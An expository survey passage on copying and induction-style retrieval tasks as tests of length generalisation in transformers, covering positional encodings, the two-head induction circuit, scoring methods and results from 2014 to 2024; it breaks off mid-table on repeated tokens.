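# Copying and induction-head tasks as tests of length generalisation in transformers

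## The tasks, the positional encodings and the induction head

Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any in a model's training data. Copying is one of the standard tests of it in transformers because the task is easy to state and easy to check. In a typical experiment, researchers train a small transformer from scratch to reproduce strings of 1 to 50 symbols, then test it on strings of up to 150. A related task, induction-style retrieval, isolates a single step of copying. The model receives a string and a query symbol, and must return the symbol that followed the query in the string.

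A transformer could copy by a rule that works at any length, such as "find the current symbol in the source and output its successor", or it could learn patterns that hold only for the spacings in its training data. The two are hard to tell apart from the model's outputs up to length 50, but they should diverge beyond that. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, therefore treat a test on longer inputs as an indication of whether the model has learned the right algorithm. How good an indication it is depends on seemingly minor details, most of which concern what the model receives as input.

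### Next-token prediction and attention

A transformer language model reads a sequence of tokens, which in these experiments are mostly single symbols, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score (a logit) for being the next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token every time, which suits copying because only one answer is right.

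Inside the model every position holds a vector of numbers, which starts out as a learned representation of the token there. Each layer of the network then adds information to it. The component that moves information between positions is the attention head. For position i it computes a query vector q(i), and for each position j a key vector k(j) and a value vector v(j). The score s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) measures how well query and key match. A softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

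w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, j′)), with the sum running over all j′ ≤ i.

The head then adds the weighted sum of the values, Σ w(i, j) v(j), to the vector at position i. Position i "attends to" position j when w(i, j) is large.

The limit j ≤ i is the causal mask, which gives position i access only to itself and earlier positions. During training a transformer predicts every token of a sequence in one pass, and without the mask each position could copy its answer from the next one. A layer contains several heads that run in parallel. A head in a later layer can use what an earlier layer wrote into the vectors, and the copying mechanism below depends on this.

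### Three tasks written out

Copying needs markers, since nothing else separates the source string from the copy. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, use SOS to open the sequence, SEP to close the source string and EOS to close the copy. A unique copy, where no symbol occurs twice in the string, is written like this:

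`SOS a c b SEP a c b EOS`

A repeated copy, where symbols may recur, differs only in the string:

`SOS b a b b SEP b a b b EOS`

The model receives everything up to and including SEP and has to produce the rest, EOS included. In induction-style retrieval a query takes the place of the copy:

`SOS a c b d SEP c`, with the answer `b`

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) uses this format. It also includes mirror-image versions, where the model must return the token before the query, and versions where the query occurs several times and the model must use either the first or the last occurrence. The answer is always one token. Copying a string of n symbols takes n + 1 such predictions in a row, including the prediction to stop.

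The markers vary a little between groups. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, end the source with an end-of-input marker and then add a separate token to cue the copy. Zhou and colleagues put a single ">" between source and copy. They also compute the training loss on every token, including the prompt, whereas Huang and colleagues compute it on the copy alone. "Length" nearly always means the length n of the source string. The full sequence has 2n + 3 tokens, and the model reads all of them except the final EOS, which it only predicts. A string of 50 symbols therefore occupies 102 positions, and one of 150 occupies 302.

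The unique and repeated copy tasks differ in alphabet size as well as repetition, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of repetition. A string without repeats cannot be longer than its alphabet, so unique copy needs a large one. Zhou and colleagues use 100 symbols, and a test at length 150 needs at least 150. For repeated copy, they use only two symbols, as do Huang and colleagues. This guarantees a great deal of repetition.

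### How a transformer gets its positions

Attention scores compare the contents of two positions, so without positional encodings, shuffling the tokens before position i would not change a single layer's output at position i. Positional encodings add the missing information about order, and a few schemes recur throughout the copying literature.

The simplest positional encoding is learned absolute positional encoding (APE), in which the model stores one trainable vector p(i) for each position i in the sequence and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. Sinusoidal encoding also adds a vector for each position, but computes it with a fixed formula in which each pair of coordinates holds the sine and cosine of i at its own wavelength. The formula gives a vector for position 5,000 even if every training sequence was much shorter.

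Other schemes change the attention score instead of the token vectors. A relative bias adds to s(i, j) a learned number that depends only on the distance i − j, usually with one shared number for all distances past some cap. ALiBi subtracts m × (i − j), where the slope m is a constant that differs from head to head. At a distance of 150, a head with slope 1/2 subtracts 75, which outweighs any plausible match, while a head with slope 1/256 subtracts about 0.6 and can still attend that far back. RoPE, rotary positional encoding, groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to its position. If the query at i turns by iθ and the key at j by jθ, the common part of the two rotations cancels in the dot product and only (i − j)θ remains. Different pairs use different values of θ, so some turn faster than others. Guo and colleagues point out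 that RoPE and ALiBi alter only the attention weights, so the value vectors that a head moves contain no positional information.

The last option, called NoPE, is to use no positional encoding. The model still gets information about order from the causal mask, because position i can attend to exactly i tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives SOS a weight of 1/i, and later layers can in principle infer the position from that weight. But the signal is faint, since the weight only falls from 0.0100 to 0.0099 between positions 100 and 101.

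Learned APE has an obvious weakness in a length test. If every training sequence starts at position 1 and the strings run to 50 symbols, training adjusts only p(1) to p(102). The vectors from p(103) on receive no gradient and keep their random starting values, though weight decay may shrink them. On a test string of 51 symbols, the last two input tokens therefore have random vectors added to them. At 150 symbols, this happens at 200 of the 302 positions. The model will almost certainly fail, and the failure won't show whether it had learned to copy.

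The remedy is to vary the positions of the training examples so that every position vector gets trained. Huang and colleagues give the model N position vectors, enough for the longest test input, and place each training sequence at a random offset between 0 and the largest value at which it still fits. A short string may then occupy positions 1 to 20 in one batch and 240 to 259 in another. Zhou and colleagues achieve the same result by "packing" many independent examples into a context of 512 tokens and shifting the window at random, as developers of large language models do. At test time they present a single example, unpacked and unshifted. Packing makes the training task slightly harder because the model has to ignore the other strings in front of the current one, whereas with offsets alone those positions are empty.

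Random offsets train every position vector, but not every pair of them. When the model copies a string of n symbols, the next symbol to copy always lies n places before its latest output. If training strings have at most 50 symbols, the longest such distance in training is 50 places. Two positions 150 apart never appear in the same sequence, so nothing in training sets the attention score between them. In their theory, Huang and colleagues add a penalty on the scores between pairs of position vectors, which discourages accidental attention between positions that never appeared together in training. They argue that the standard random initialisation of a wide network has a similar effect.

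The jump of n places is also awkward for relative schemes. A relative bias can easily express a fixed distance such as "three places back", but in copying the right distance depends on the string's length. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) shows the problem in a small experiment, with training strings of 1 to 5 symbols and test strings of up to 10. GPT-2 with a plain relative encoding showed almost no length generalisation at a point in training where the same model, with an encoding modified to suit this format, was already close to perfect.

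A transformer that copies by distance must therefore work out n for each string and then attend to the position n steps away. A transformer can also copy without using n.

### The induction circuit, step by step

The mechanism uses two attention heads in successive layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and writes that position's token into the current position as a label. In the later layer, an induction head uses the current token as its query and the labels as its keys. It attends to the position whose label matches the current token, which is just after that token's earlier occurrence, and raises the logit of the token there. The table shows what the two heads do on `SOS a c b SEP a c b EOS`.

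| Position | Token read | Label from the previous-token head | Induction head attends to | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SOS | none | | |
| 2 | a | SOS | | |
| 3 | c | a | | |
| 4 | b | c | | |
| 5 | SEP | b | position 2 (label SOS) | a |
| 6 | a | SEP | position 3 (label a) | c |
| 7 | c | a | position 4 (label c) | b |
| 8 | b | c | position 5 (label b) | EOS |

Positions 6 and 7 are the simple case. At position 6, the model has just produced `a`. Of the positions it can attend to, only position 3 has the label `a`. The token there is `c`, so the model outputs `c`. The same lookup at position 7 gives `b`.

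To copy the first token, the model must also have learned to match the query SEP to the label SOS. At position 5 the current token is SEP, and no position carries the label SEP yet. With the learned match, the head attends to position 2 and returns `a`. Induction heads in ordinary language models do not quite do this by default. According to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, which analyses such heads on ordinary text, they often attend to the first token of the sequence when the current token has not appeared before. In a copying task, that would return SOS, the token just before the correct one.

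To stop, the model needs one more fact of the same kind. At position 8 the current token is the final `b`, and the only position with the label `b` is position 5, which holds SEP. The induction head thus retrieves SEP, which the output layer has to translate into EOS. Guo and colleagues build this step into a hand-constructed transformer, whose fixed readout maps each ordinary token to itself and the end-of-input marker to the end-of-sequence marker. Zhou and colleagues avoid both extra facts through their choice of markers. In their copying program, one START marker opens both the source and the copy, and one END marker closes both. The step after the second START is then an ordinary lookup of what followed the first START, and the step that outputs END is an ordinary lookup too.

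None of this involves counting. The model stops when the lookup runs past the end of the source string, which happens at the right point whether the string has 3 symbols or 300. A network trained to emit an end marker can time its stop in other ways on short strings, but these do not carry over to longer ones. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) reports that, on a task whose outputs are sequences of actions such as "turn left" and "walk", models trained with an end marker ended their longer outputs too early. When the experimenters controlled the stopping point instead, the same models tended to repeat the last token or emit unrelated ones past the longest training length. Zhou and colleagues found that premature end markers were also the likely cause of failure on a counting task, where models still stepped from one number to the next almost perfectly at every length.

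The induction circuit uses position only in the previous-token head, which always attends one position back. With random offsets, every pair of neighbouring positions, (57, 58) as much as (257, 258), appears together in training, so a model with learned APE can learn this step for all of them even though its training strings never exceed 50 symbols. RoPE and relative biases can express "one position back" directly. NoPE has no direct way to single out the neighbouring token, a difficulty that Huang and colleagues make precise in their theory.

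The induction head's own step depends on length more than the table suggests, because attention is a softmax and the matching position has to outweigh all the others combined. Suppose the match scores 6 and every other position scores 0. With 50 other positions, the match receives exp(6) / (exp(6) + 50), or about 89% of the weight. With 300 others, it receives 57%. A head that has learned exactly the right rule can therefore still lose weight on the match as the string grows, and training on short strings creates little pressure to learn a larger margin than those strings require. Huang and colleagues remove this effect from their theoretical model by multiplying all scores by the logarithm of the input length.

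They also give a formula for what the induction head computes. The probability that a token σ comes next is the number of earlier places where σ followed the current token, divided by the number of earlier places where the current token occurred. If all tokens are unique, this fraction is 1 for the right successor and 0 for everything else. If tokens repeat, the probability is split between several candidates, which is why repeated strings break the circuit.

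*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a different, "pointer-arithmetic" version of induction in GPT-2, which has learned position vectors. The earlier head attends from the current `a` at position 6 to the previous `a` at position 2 and copies that position's vector, p(2), into the current position. The later head shifts the vector forward by one to match p(3) and attends there. The result is the same `c`, but this version depends on well-trained position vectors at both ends of the jump, so untrained positions would hurt it far more.

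### Finding induction heads with random tokens

Olsson and colleagues wanted to find induction heads in models too large to analyse by hand, so they defined these heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend back to the token that induction would predict next (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

To test prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and least common ones, repeated the block four times and put a start token in front. From the second block on, induction predicts every token and is almost the only method that does. A head's score is the average attention weight it puts on the position that induction would select, so an ideal head scores 1. The copying test uses 25 random tokens without repetition. It measures how much the head raises the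 logit of the attended token compared with the other tokens in the sample, on a scale from −1 to 1. A third score, for previous-token heads, is the average attention weight from each position to the one before it on ordinary text. They averaged every score over ten examples and applied the tests to 34 models, from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

Random tokens remove other clues. In a normal sentence, a head might favour the right word because of grammar or because the word is common. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the same reason for using random tokens. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could also compute matching and copying from the weights, and the results agreed well with those from random tokens.

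Of the two scores, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses only prefix matching, on the ground that copying ability is spread over nearly all heads and so does little to distinguish induction heads. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher with experience at the safety laboratory Redwood Research, raises a more basic objection to identifying these heads by score. "Induction head" has two definitions, one by mechanism (the two-head circuit, worked out in toy models) and one by score, and readers often confuse them. A high score in a large model does not establish that the two-head circuit produces it, and it is weak evidence of what the head does on real text, where the same head may have other functions. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) partly support this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*.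 They found a separate set of heads that copy whole words by meaning, while token-level induction heads are vital for verbatim tasks such as copying nonsense. When they disabled the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text instead of copying it word for word.

These concerns matter a good deal when the same tests are run on pretrained models, but less for a small transformer trained only on random strings, because its heads have learned no grammar or meaning they could use instead.

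### Scoring a copy

Researchers usually report length tests by length bin. Huang and colleagues train on strings of up to 50 symbols and test on three sets of 2,000 strings each, with lengths of up to 50, 51 to 100, and 101 to 150. They use the lowest bin to check that the model learned the task, the middle bin to choose between model configurations, and the top bin to measure length generalisation.

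Accuracy on a length bin is an average over the lengths in it, so it can hide a sharp drop. A model with a hard limit, which copies perfectly up to length 75 and never beyond, scores 50% on the bin from 51 to 100. An unreliable model that gets half the strings right at every length in the bin has the same score. Plots of accuracy against length show the difference, and Zhou and colleagues and Guo and colleagues include them for some of their tests.

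Within a bin, the score is normally exact-match accuracy, the share of test strings on which every output token is right. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, independently, it copies a 100-token string without error with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and a 150-token string with probability about 0.22. To get 95% of 150-token strings exactly right, it needs about 99.97% accuracy per token. A steep fall in exact match between two bins can therefore come from a small, constant error rate per token with no change of mechanism, so it helps to see both exact-match and per-token accuracy.

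Per-token accuracy alone overstates how well a model copies, especially on the two-symbol task, where random guessing gets half the tokens right on average. Random guessing gets an entire 50-symbol string right less than once in 10^15 attempts.

Copying results also depend on the model's input while it produces the copy. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct prefix at every step, so a mistake on the tenth symbol does not affect the input for the eleventh. Guo and colleagues evaluate their small models with teacher forcing and count a copy as exact only if every prediction is right, including the end marker.

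Teacher forcing and free generation give the same exact-match result under greedy decoding. If every teacher-forced prediction is right, free generation produces the same copy, and if any is wrong, free generation makes its first error at the same position. The two methods differ only after that error. Teacher forcing restores the correct prefix, so an induction circuit continues with the next symbol. In free generation, the circuit continues from the wrong token, perhaps from another part of the string, and may skip a stretch or never reach the end. Per-token accuracy under teacher forcing can therefore be high even when the model's actual output is useless.

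### What success and failure license

The inference under test is that success on longer strings suggests a general procedure, while failure suggests a procedure bound to the training lengths. The inference from success is the stronger of the two. A model that has trained on strings of at most 50 symbols and copies strings of 101 to 150 symbols exactly cannot be using stored answers for those lengths, so it must have some rule that extends at least that far. Measurements inside the trained model are needed to tell whether that rule is the induction circuit.

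Failure has many more possible causes. Zhou and colleagues do not expect perfect generalisation to arbitrary lengths even from a model that has learned the right program, because optimisation is noisy and arithmetic has finite precision. They also count a failure as informative only if the model reached near-optimal performance on the training lengths, and Huang and colleagues, for most of their tasks, average only over runs that got 100% there. These criteria exclude models that never learned the task, but a failure could still come from untrained position vectors, if the experimenters left out random offsets, or from an attention margin too small for 300 positions. The fault could also be in the final step alone. If the score includes the end marker, a model that reproduces all 150 symbols but doesn't stop gets the same zero as one that goes wrong at the second symbol.

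## Early copying tests and the first comparisons of positional encodings (2014–2023)

### Copying as a test of memory

Before transformers existed, researchers used copying to test memory in neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size, so it must fit a whole string into that state to reproduce it. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information over many steps, has the same limit. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, attached an external memory to a network and used copying to test what the memory added.

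The Neural Turing Machine (NTM) has a controller network and a memory, which for the copy task holds 128 rows of 20 numbers. At every step the controller produces a set of weights over the rows and reads or writes in proportion to them, much as an attention head reads from positions. It can find a row by content, comparing a key vector with every row and putting the similarities through a softmax. It can also find a row by location, shifting the weights from the previous step, for instance by one row. Each shift blurs the weights slightly. If each shift puts 0.8 of the weight on the intended row and 0.1 on either side, then after 100 steps the weight is spread over more than a dozen rows. The controller can counter this by sharpening the weights, raising each to a power and renormalising.

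Graves and colleagues trained the network to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors, each followed by a delimiter, and tested it on sequences of up to 120. The network received no input while it produced the copy, so it could not look up its own last output, as an induction head does, and had to track its position in the sequence by other means.

The NTM copied test sequences of 10, 20, 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120 it made a few small errors and wrote one vector twice, which pushed everything after it back by one step. The output was nearly a correct copy, but the loss was high because it compares output and target position by position. The LSTM was almost perfect up to length 20 and failed beyond it. As the sequences grew longer, it even copied a shorter stretch correctly at the start.

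Graves and colleagues also examined how the network produced these results. During the copy, it read from the same rows it had written to, in the same order. They concluded that it writes each vector to the next free row, uses content-based lookup to return to the first row when the delimiter arrives, and then steps through the rows one at a time. This procedure works the same way at any length until the sequence outgrows the 128 rows, when the shifts wrap around and overwrite earlier entries. Just over half of all 20-vector sequences contain a repeated vector, since only 256 vectors are possible, but repeats don't disrupt the copying because the network steps by location.

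*Neural Turing Machines* (2016), a later report with the same main title, repeats the test at the same five lengths and reports accurate copies. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) compares learning speed, not length generalisation, and reports that networks with external memory learned the copy task four to five times faster than an LSTM.

The 2014 experiments included two more tasks that bear on later work. In one, which Graves and colleagues call "repeat copy", the network must output a sequence a given number of times and then emit an end marker. They trained it on sequences of up to ten vectors, repeated up to ten times. With more repetitions, the NTM still copied the sequence fairly accurately, but it failed to keep count and emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh.

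The other task, associative recall, is an early form of induction-style retrieval. The network reads a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then receives one of them again and must return the item that followed it. After training on lists of two to six items, the better of two NTM versions was nearly perfect on lists of up to 12. The controller stores a compressed summary of each item, finds the query's summary by content and moves one row forward. This mechanism resembles the pointer-arithmetic induction that Olsson and colleagues later reported in GPT-2.

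### The first transformer results and the end token

A transformer keeps a vector for every position, so it does not have to compress a string into a fixed-size state. But Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) reported in *Universal Transformers* that standard transformers fail to copy strings longer than those in their training data. They wrote that recurrent models handle such tasks "with ease", which is hard to reconcile with the LSTM's failure to copy longer strings in the NTM experiments.

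They attributed the failure to the transformer's fixed stack of different layers, which gives it no particular tendency to learn a repeated operation. Their Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, and an optional mechanism decides how many passes each position needs. They reported that it consistently beat both LSTMs and standard transformers on several algorithmic tasks. Their explanation is incomplete for copying, because the induction circuit needs only two layers and each output symbol takes one lookup.

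Models struggle with long outputs partly because they must decide when to stop. Suppose training strings have a uniformly random length from 1 to 50. A copy that has reached 10 symbols then ends there with probability 1/41, one that has reached 49 ends with probability 1/2, and one that has reached 50 always ends. Position therefore helps predict the end token, and a model that always stops by the fiftieth symbol is never penalised for it in training. The same model would stop too early on every string of 100 symbols.

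*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* separates this failure from a failure to produce the right content. The study compared models trained on data with end tokens to models trained on the same data without them. Both were scored with a "length oracle", which bars the end token and cuts the output at its true length. A model that only stops too early fails the ordinary test but passes with the oracle, while one that cannot produce the content fails both.

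None of their tasks is copying, but their transformer results on SCAN, a synthetic dataset that pairs commands such as "walk left twice" with action sequences, show how large the effect can be. Each score is the median exact-match accuracy of five runs on outputs longer than the training cutoff. The longest outputs have 48 tokens.

| Longest training output | End token, ordinary scoring | End token, true length supplied | No end token in training, true length supplied |
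|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tokens | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 30 tokens | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 36 tokens | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a cutoff of 36, the transformer had learned the task completely but scored zero under ordinary scoring. At a cutoff of 22, the oracle recovers only about half, and the remaining failures have a different cause. About 80% of the test examples at that cutoff use a type of command that never occurs in training, because even its shortest output exceeds the cutoff.

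LSTMs behaved differently. At the 22-token cutoff, an LSTM trained with end tokens scored 0.16, or 0.18 when given the true length, while one trained without them scored 0.61. Training with end tokens had therefore harmed the content of the LSTM's output as well as its length. Plots of its internal states showed that once the end token became the most likely output, the states stayed in one cluster instead of moving between the clusters for different actions. In a bracket-matching task, the states of LSTMs trained with end tokens were also sorted by position in the sequence, and these models did much worse on inputs ten times longer than in training. In German-to-English translation, however, removing the end token made no consistent difference, perhaps because ordinary text contains other clues to length.

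A low exact-match score on copying long strings is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers also score the model with the length supplied. The ordinary score is still needed, because a model in use has to find the end by itself.

### Duplicating a string

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested copying without requiring the model to decide when to stop. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and grouped the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to process them. In their copying task, Duplicate String, the model must write a binary string twice, so `abaab` becomes `abaababaab`. Training strings had 1 to 40 symbols and test strings 41 to 500. The input ended with one blank token for every output symbol, which gave the output length, and the transformer filled in all the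 blanks in a single pass, without a causal mask.

The score is per-token accuracy averaged over the test lengths, for the best of 10 random seeds and three learning rates. For transformers, Delétang and colleagues also took the best of five positional encoding options, including no encoding. Guessing scores 50%. The transformer scored 52.8%, the LSTM 57.6%, and a recurrent network with a memory tape 100%. The tape network was helped by a built-in move that jumps exactly the input's length, which is the quantity a network needs if it copies by distance.

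The transformer's 52.8%, the best result among the five options, is no better than a model would get by ignoring order and filling every blank with the string's more common symbol. That strategy gets slightly more than half the tokens right because a random binary string is rarely split exactly evenly, and it averages about 52.8% over lengths 41 to 500. A transformer without positional encoding or a causal mask cannot do better, since it treats its input as an unordered collection of tokens.

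Delétang and colleagues attributed the failure to the positional encodings, which take on new values as strings grow. In a transformer trained to reverse strings, the first layer's activations at length 50 looked much like those at length 40, but those at length 150 were completely different. Neither longer training nor larger models helped. With relative encodings, Duplicate String scores stayed between 50.0% and 55.3% across depths of 5 to 25 layers and training runs of 100,000 to 10 million steps.

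They concluded that transformers cannot duplicate a string much longer than those in training. An appendix to the same study contains a counterexample, in which transformers learned to generate the output one token at a time through a causally masked decoder, with each prediction fed back in as the next input. The best run scored 100% on Duplicate String, and the mean over seeds was 92.7%. The earlier failure came from the single-pass format, and most later work on copying uses token-by-token generation. Even with token-by-token generation, the best transformer scored only 53.5% at reversing a string.

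The strings in this test are binary, so the task is copying with repeated tokens. An induction circuit that looks up only the last token fails on such strings, so the successful decoder must have used something else. Delétang and colleagues suspected that it aligned input and output through relative positions. They stopped generation at the desired length here too, so the 100% score does not measure whether the model can decide when to stop.

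### Randomised positions

If unfamiliar positions cause the failure, one remedy is to use large position numbers during training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, with the same 15 tasks, training and test lengths, and single-pass format. For a sequence of n tokens, they draw n different numbers between 1 and 2,048 and sort them to get the positions, so four tokens might have positions 17, 310, 958 and 1,820. This preserves the order of the tokens, but the exact distances between positions carry no information. They draw new positions for every batch and use the same procedure at test time.

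The table gives the scores for Duplicate String and Missing Duplicate. In Missing Duplicate, the model sees a doubled string with one symbol hidden (`ab_aba`) and must supply that symbol. This takes a single copying step, since the answer is at the same position in the other half.

| Encoding | Duplicate String, standard | Duplicate String, randomised | Missing Duplicate, standard | Missing Duplicate, randomised |
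|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | n/a | 52.5% | n/a |
| Sinusoidal | 50.7% | 72.4% | 51.3% | 52.5% |
| Learned absolute | 50.8% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| Relative | 51.7% | 75.1% | 54.0% | 100.0% |
| ALiBi | 51.3% | 68.9% | 54.3% | 79.7% |
| RoPE | 50.9% | 68.9% | 56.5% | 88.7% |

Randomisation raised accuracy by 12.0 percentage points on average across the 15 tasks and left performance within the training lengths largely unchanged. Sorting the random positions was essential. With sinusoidal encodings and unsorted positions, accuracy on Duplicate String fell back to 52.8%, the score of the symbol-counting strategy.

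The gains on Duplicate String are real, but the model still falls well short of copying reliably. Its per-token average of 75.1% is below the 90% at which Delétang and colleagues counted a task as solved. That average could reflect excellent copies just above length 40 and guessing on longer strings, or errors at every length. Unfamiliar positions were therefore one of several causes of the failure. Ruoss and colleagues agree, and name the way attention spreads out over longer sequences as another.

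Randomised positions also affect the induction circuit differently from the random offsets that Huang and colleagues used. An offset keeps the previous token exactly one position back. With randomised positions the gap varies, averaging about 50 positions when 40 tokens are spread over 2,048 places and about 4 when 500 tokens are. A previous-token head therefore cannot learn a fixed distance and has to find the nearest earlier position.

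The method's main practical drawback is that experimenters must know the longest test length in advance to choose the range. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) extend the idea in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* by drawing positions from a continuous range instead of whole numbers. They apply this to sinusoidal encodings, RoPE and ALiBi, and report better length generalisation.

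### Five encodings in decoder-only models

These comparisons did not show how the encodings behave in the most widely used kind of model, which has a causal mask and generates one token at a time. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained such models from scratch with five options: sinusoidal absolute encoding, RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE and the relative bias from Google's T5 model. T5's bias caps distances at 128 and, below that, groups longer distances into progressively wider ranges that share a value. They left out learned APE because it has no vectors for positions beyond those in training, so their results do not show how it performs when random offsets train every vector.

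They used ten tasks. Two were simple string operations (copying and reversing), six were mathematical or logical, such as addition, sorting and parity, and two were existing length-generalisation datasets, SCAN among them. For the copy task, the model read an instruction, "Copy the following words:", followed by the tokens. The task came in several variants:

- The input is one token repeated, so the model has only to count.
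- The model replaces the input tokens with another token.
- The input is a random sequence from the vocabulary, which the model must reproduce in order.
- The first and third variants also have harder "2x" versions.

These variants test different things. When every token is the same, the model can hardly get the content wrong, so exact-match accuracy depends almost entirely on stopping at the right point. If the tokens are drawn at random from a vocabulary as large as an ordinary language model's, a string of 40 would almost never contain a repeat, so the third variant would be close to a unique copy.

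The string and mathematical tasks used training lengths of 1 to 20 and test lengths of 1 to 40, with 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples per task. Scoring was by exact match under greedy decoding. Each model had 12 layers, 12 heads and about 107 million weights, which is large for strings this short. Every combination of dataset and encoding was run with three random seeds.

All encodings shared one set of hyperparameters: a learning rate of 0.00003, weight decay of 0.05, dropout of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and 40,000 training steps. In an initial experiment, Kazemnejad and colleagues tried a few alternatives, including learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00005 and weight decays of 0 and 0.1, and saw no significant difference. They took the number of layers, the width and the dropout rate from a standard software library.

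At the training lengths, most models were perfect or nearly perfect on most tasks, and the encodings gave different results only on longer inputs. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the encodings by mean rank across tasks, and NoPE came first. T5's relative bias was the best explicit encoding in most tests, but NoPE matched or beat it. ALiBi came in the middle. RoPE and sinusoidal encoding did poorly, though RoPE was slightly better. The result was awkward for developers, who were moving large models to RoPE at the time.

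The ranking is weaker evidence about copying than it seems, because a mean rank does not show how far apart the encodings are, copying was one of ten tasks, and the longest test strings were only twice the training length. The biggest problem is that all the encodings shared the same hyperparameters, which can favour whichever encoding they happen to suit. A different depth, width or dropout rate could change the order. Delétang and colleagues and Ruoss and colleagues instead reported the best of 30 runs, chosen by its score on the test lengths, so their results show what an architecture can learn in its luckiest run.

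### How a model without positional encoding finds its place

NoPE succeeded even though Ruoss and colleagues' models without a positional encoding could not distinguish token order at all. NoPE uses a causal mask, which their models lacked. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that with the mask, a single layer is enough to recover position.

In their construction, every token's embedding has a 1 in its first coordinate, and only the start token has a 1 in its second. One head builds its keys from the first coordinate, so all keys are identical and it attends equally to every token up to the current one. It takes its values from the second coordinate, so its output at position t is the start token's weight, 1/t. The feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, then turns 1/t into t.

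Later layers can turn absolute positions into relative ones. A head at position t forms the query (1, −t), and the key at position i is (i, 1). Their dot product is i − t, so the attention score becomes a content term plus a term that depends only on distance.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that they work on longer strings. The feed-forward step is the weak point because, although it can approximate the conversion from 1/t to t over any limited range, training constrains it only for the values of t that occur in training. The distance term is also largest when i = t, so on its own it makes a head attend to its own position, whereas a previous-token head needs the peak one place earlier. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the first layer could write other functions of position, which would allow more complex schemes.

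In models trained on SCAN, NoPE's attention patterns were most like those of T5's relative bias and least like those of RoPE and sinusoidal encoding. The distance between two models at each layer was measured by their most similar pair of heads. On addition with written-out intermediate steps, NoPE and T5's bias attended to both nearby and distant tokens, while ALiBi strongly favoured nearby ones. Copying needs both kinds of attention, nearby for the previous token and distant for the source string.

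Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models of 1.3 billion weights on program code, one each with NoPE, ALiBi and RoPE, using a context of 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity, a score for next-token prediction where lower is better, on files of 2,250 to 2,500 tokens. The three models were nearly equal at 1,024 tokens of context. At 1,400, NoPE scored 2.2, ALiBi 2.4 and RoPE 155. At 1,800, ALiBi did better than NoPE, scoring 14 against 30. In a preliminary test, the three models performed identically after fine-tuning on the original tasks. The test strings were far shorter than the pretraining context, so none of the positions were new to the models.

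### What researchers believed at the end of 2023

At the end of 2023, the best available evidence favoured NoPE for length generalisation in decoder-only transformers, with T5's relative bias close behind. ALiBi looked mediocre, and RoPE and sinusoidal encoding looked poor. Kazemnejad and colleagues concluded that explicit encodings were not essential for generalising to longer sequences and that removing them was promising. Zhou and colleagues focused less on the encoding, proposing in their RASP-L conjecture the same year that success depends on whether the task has a short program that a transformer can run.

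This ranking was the view at the time, but later hyperparameter searches contradicted it for unique copy, and one in 2024 reversed the NoPE result.

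## Strings with unique tokens and strings with repeats (2023–2024)

A transformer that can copy longer strings of unique tokens than it saw in training fails completely, after the same training, when the strings contain repeats. Both tasks require the model to reproduce the input exactly, so the difference must lie in how it finds its place in the source string. This comparison is the main evidence that length generalisation depends on the task and not only on the positional encoding.

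### Why a repeat breaks the induction circuit

Suppose a model has to copy the string `a b a a`:

`SOS a b a a SEP a b a a EOS`

The token `a` occurs three times in the source string, and the tokens after it are `b`, `a` and SEP. After the model writes the first `a` of its copy, an induction head matches all three occurrences equally well, so the induction-head formula from Huang and colleagues gives each of the three following tokens a probability of 1/3.

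The problem gets worse as the copy proceeds, because the model's output becomes part of its input and adds more occurrences to match. The table shows the head's behaviour during a correct copy.

| Latest token | Tokens that followed it earlier | Correct next token | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP (matched to SOS) | a | a | 1 |
| first a of the copy | b, a, SEP | b | 1/3 |
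| b | a | a | 1 |
| second a | b, a, SEP, b | a | 1/4 |
| third a | b, a, SEP, b, a | SEP (output as EOS) | 1/5 |

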